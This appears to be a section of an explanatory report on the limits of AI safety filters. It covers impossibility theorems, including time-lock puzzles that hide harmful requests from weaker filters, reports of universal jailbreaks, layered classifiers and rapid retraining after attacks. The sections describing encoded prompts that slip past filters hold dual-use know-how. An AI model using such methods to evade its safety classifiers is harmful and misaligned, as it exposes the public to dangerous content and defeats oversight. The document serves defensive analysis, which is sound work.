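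Their formal results are more sweeping. The first applies Rice's theorem, a classic result about computer programs. Let $L(M)$ be the behaviour of program $M$, and let $\mathbb{P}$ be the set of permitted behaviours. Unless $\mathbb{P}$ contains every possible behaviour or none, no algorithm can decide for every program whether

$$L(M) \in \mathbb{P}$$

No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will do something forbidden. For any program A, we can build a new program that runs A, discards its output and then does something forbidden. The new program misbehaves exactly when A finishes, so a perfect checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved that no general method can do that.

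So no filter can judge every program correctly, whatever its training data. But the theorem assumes unlimited program length and memory, and Glukhov and colleagues note that it doesn't strictly apply to real systems. It also rules out only a filter that never passes a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. A filter that blocked every program it couldn't verify would never pass a harmful one, but it would block many harmless ones. The theorem also gives no error rate, and antivirus software is useful despite facing the same limit.

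The second result covers text of limited length. Suppose the model can apply any reversible code to its answer, and an output filter has to block anything that could be forbidden content in code. For any allowed text $a$ and forbidden text $b$, there is a code that swaps them. When the model prints $a$, the user may be able to decode it as $b$, so the filter has to block $a$. If even one text is forbidden, the filter must therefore block everything.

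This proof depends heavily on requiring the filter to block all text that could conceivably be harmful, while a practical classifier blocks text that is likely to be harmful. The filter in the proof also sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say that the result doesn't cover filters that read both the prompt and the output, and an exchange classifier may see the user's request for the code. Most attackers also couldn't specify the swap, because they would need to know the forbidden text in advance. They would have to use a general method such as encryption, whose output is easier to notice because it usually looks like gibberish.

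In 2023, language models often made mistakes in applying codes, which was a practical objection to the proof. Today's models follow complicated instructions much more reliably and can run programs to do the encoding, so the proof's assumption about the model is closer to the truth than it was. However, its assumption about the filter now describes fewer of the systems in use.

### When the filter has less computing power than the model

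*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit that applies to prompts of ordinary length. Let $G$ be a program that writes innocent prompts and rarely repeats itself. Then there is a second program $G'$, about as fast as $G$, whose prompts can make some language model $M'$ produce harmful answers. No filter that runs significantly faster than $M'$ can distinguish those prompts from the ones $G$ writes.

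If $F(z)=1$ means that the filter blocks prompt $z$, the second property is

$$\Big|\Pr_{z\sim G'}[F(z)=1] - \Pr_{z\sim G}[F(z)=1]\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

for a very small $\varepsilon$. The first probability is the filter's detection rate and the second is its false positive rate. A filter that blocks 0.1% of the innocent prompts therefore catches only about 0.1% of these attacks, and moving the threshold changes both rates together. Adding attacks from $G'$ to the training data doesn't help either, because the retrained classifier is still a fast filter and the theorem covers all of them.

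The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic problem that is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator picks two large primes $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $n$, and chooses a random number $r$. The solution is

$$r^{\,2^t} \bmod n$$

Anyone who knows only $n$ and $r$ has to square $r$ and reduce the result modulo $n$, $t$ times in a row. The creator also knows the primes $p$ and $q$, so they can compute $e = 2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1)$ and then $r^e \bmod n$, which gives the same answer faster. With $p=7$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, repeated squaring takes ten steps, while the shortcut gives $e = 1024 \bmod 60 = 4$ and the answer $2^4 = 16$. With realistic numbers, the creator can set $t$ so that the language model has time to solve the puzzle and the filter doesn't.

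$G'$ hides a harmful request by encrypting it with the puzzle's solution as the key. A program that writes text makes many random choices of words, and $G'$ makes these choices using the bits of the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of random bits. Those bits look random to anyone who can't solve the puzzle in time, so the prompt looks like any other from $G$. The model $M'$ recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

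The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist. For this version, that means there is no fast way to do the repeated squaring without knowing the primes, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers widely believe this is true for ordinary computers. A large quantum computer would break this puzzle, but other time-lock puzzles may resist one.

It is unclear what the theorem implies about real models, because it shows only that some model defeats every fast filter, not that all models do. Ball and colleagues built $M'$ to look for hidden puzzles, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. A later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), replies that an outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter a model whose workings it can't inspect. Its filter would have to work for any model, so one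 counterexample is enough to rule it out. This is a good reply for a regulator, but it matters less to a developer that guards its own model and has no reason to build $M'$.

The later version also reports small experiments with two older open guard models. One let through 34% of a set of jailbreaks in plain text, and 66 to 88% when they were encoded so that the guarded model had to decode them first. The other already let through 79% in plain text, and its rate changed much less with encoding. These results show that differences in ability between filter and model matter in practice. But the encodings were well known, and a larger classifier could learn to read them from examples, so part of this gap came from missing training data.

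The proof requires the filter to have less time than $M'$, since a filter with as much time could also solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues can drop this condition if the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one. In that case, they show under even milder cryptographic assumptions that no filter with a realistic running time works. For a safety classifier, this second result would matter mainly if someone had tampered with the model or the model was deceptive.

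Developers nearly always use filters weaker than the model, because a filter of equal size could double the cost of every answer. Ball and colleagues conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. This goes further than the theorem, which concerns prompts designed to be as hard to read as possible. Recognising a plainly written weapon recipe takes much less ability than producing one.

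Systems like Cunningham and colleagues' also fall partly outside the theorem, which covers filters that read only the prompt. An exchange classifier reads the answer after the model has decoded the request, so an unencoded answer reveals the attack. The probe reads the model's internal activations, which may reflect the decoded request. An attacker would therefore have to disguise the answer as well, and the activations might still reveal the attack. A two-stage system saves compute, but an attack that gets past the weak first stage never reaches the stronger second one. In the version without a probe, the researchers set the first stage's threshold using attacks they already knew.

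Ball and colleagues' separate theorem on filtering outputs holds even when the filter is more powerful than the model, but it assumes that harm depends on consequences neither can compute. Their example is a long business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. They agree that filtering outputs is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Plain instructions for making a weapon are much closer to that easy case than the business plan is.

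### Settling for less than full coverage

A classifier may still be useful without covering the whole vulnerability space. A developer might aim only to prevent universal jailbreaks, and even an enormous vulnerability space may contain none, because each successful strategy may work on only a few questions. If harm requires many correct answers, an attacker without a universal strategy has to keep finding new ways past the classifier. This is a serious obstacle when finding a single strategy can take tens of hours.

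Anthropic defends Fable 5 on roughly these lines. The company says many jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour. It also says it deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that minor jailbreaks unlock only those requests. Its draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks rates them higher if they work on more tasks or take an attacker further beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what the attacker could already do gets the lowest rating, however reliably it works.

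Several narrow jailbreaks can add up to a broad one. In the first bounty programme on Constitutional Classifiers, the most successful participant answered six questions by combining reports. A narrow jailbreak can also be serious on its own, and Anthropic's scale allows it a higher rating if it reveals, for example, an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Preventing universal jailbreaks is therefore a better goal against projects with many difficult steps than against attacks that need only one piece of information.

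Even this narrower goal is hard to reach. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report a universal jailbreak for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. They also describe research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The other two models evidently held up much better. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, three weeks after its release, but the model had been unavailable to the public for most of that time.

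A developer can also use several layers that fail on different inputs. If two layers each miss 5% of attacks, both miss 0.25% when their errors are independent, but 5% when they miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifiers' scores than the classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used much less computation.

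The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. More importantly, they trained the probe and the classifiers on the same kind of synthetic data, so a technique missing from that data could get past all of them. An adaptive attacker will also look for inputs on which the layers fail together, so the layers' correlation on old attacks may understate the danger. Layers that use different information, such as account monitoring and identity checks, are less likely to share a weakness. They also offer some protection against software errors, which Cunningham and colleagues found can be effective jailbreaks and which more attack data would not fix.

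### Retraining once an attack appears

A developer who can't anticipate every technique may still be able to respond quickly to new ones. The written rules behind Constitutional Classifiers make this easier, because developers can revise them and generate new training data from them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defence could learn from very few examples of an attack. It used six jailbreaking strategies against three language models, including GPT-4o. The guard model Llama-Guard-2 checked the prompts sent to each model.

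For each strategy, the researchers made three sets of attacks with different harmful goals. The first set supplied examples for the defence to learn from. The second tested the defence on the same form of the strategy, and the third tested it on an altered form, such as one with a different encoding. Another language model turned each observed example into as many as 1,000 imitations with new goals. The researchers compared five ways to use these imitations, including writing text-matching rules, adding examples to the guard's instructions and retraining the guard.

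Retraining worked best, reducing the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same form and 93.6% on the altered form after the guard had seen one successful example of each strategy. Across both tests, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of imitations. Using a stronger language model to write the imitations helped less consistently.

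The guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts after retraining, but the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat, so refusals might rise more on other traffic. The researchers had also planned the altered attacks in advance. Nobody studied the retrained guard to find a new way past it, as a determined attacker would. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one example can be enough to block close variants of an attack, but not that attackers would run out of alternatives.

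Developers have since updated deployed classifiers, though at quite different speeds. On June 12, 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The company trained a new classifier against the technique and restored access on July 1. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The case was unusual because the suspension gave Anthropic a strong reason to hurry and kept the public from using the bypass in the meantime.

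| Update | Reason | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier | A reported bypass | Less than three weeks |
| Fable 5's biology classifier | Too many false positives | Several weeks |
| Sangfor's guardrail | New jailbreak techniques | 16 to 24 hours, once staff have described the technique |

The biology update was slower partly because it was more thorough. Anthropic rewrote the rules, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and checked that the classifier still blocked dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 handed biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often after the update.

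Some fixes are much faster but don't involve retraining. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a way to take over OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with an attack on the model, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. We can infer little from a software repair about how long it takes to retrain a classifier. OpenAI has also retrained classifiers in response to outside testing. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the UK institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's biological safeguards, which led to changes in classifier training and other fixes.

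Outsiders can't yet properly compare how quickly developers fix jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers currently set their own timelines, and they propose that an independent body publish how long each model's jailbreaks take to fix. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of attacks from a few examples. Both views could be right for different attacks. Anthropic's draft severity scale also allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental ability of the model and would take a long time to patch.

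Retraining can begin only after someone notices the attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could identify harmful answers after the model gave them, for instance by slower checks or human review. Bounty programmes help if honest researchers find the same techniques as criminals and report them. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many companies offer no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. When Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply. Malicious users have no reason to report the jailbreaks they find, and the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking.

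Some of the attacks that more data can't cover are also among the least likely to be noticed. If someone splits a harmful task into innocent requests across conversations, a reviewer who reads one conversation at a time will miss it, as the classifier did. The reviewer will also miss a harmful answer written in a code they can't read. Retraining therefore helps more when the classifier lacks training data than when it lacks information or computing power.

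Rapid response also requires that the first successful attacks do only tolerable harm. Suppose monitoring has a 1% chance of detecting each successful use of a jailbreak. On average, attackers will have succeeded 100 times by the time the developer learns of the jailbreak. If they succeed 20 times a day and retraining takes two weeks, another 280 successes follow. That may be acceptable for spam or insults, but Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single harmful answer can cause great damage. It works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers or first tests the jailbreak on minor requests, because the developer then has some chance to act before serious harm occurs.
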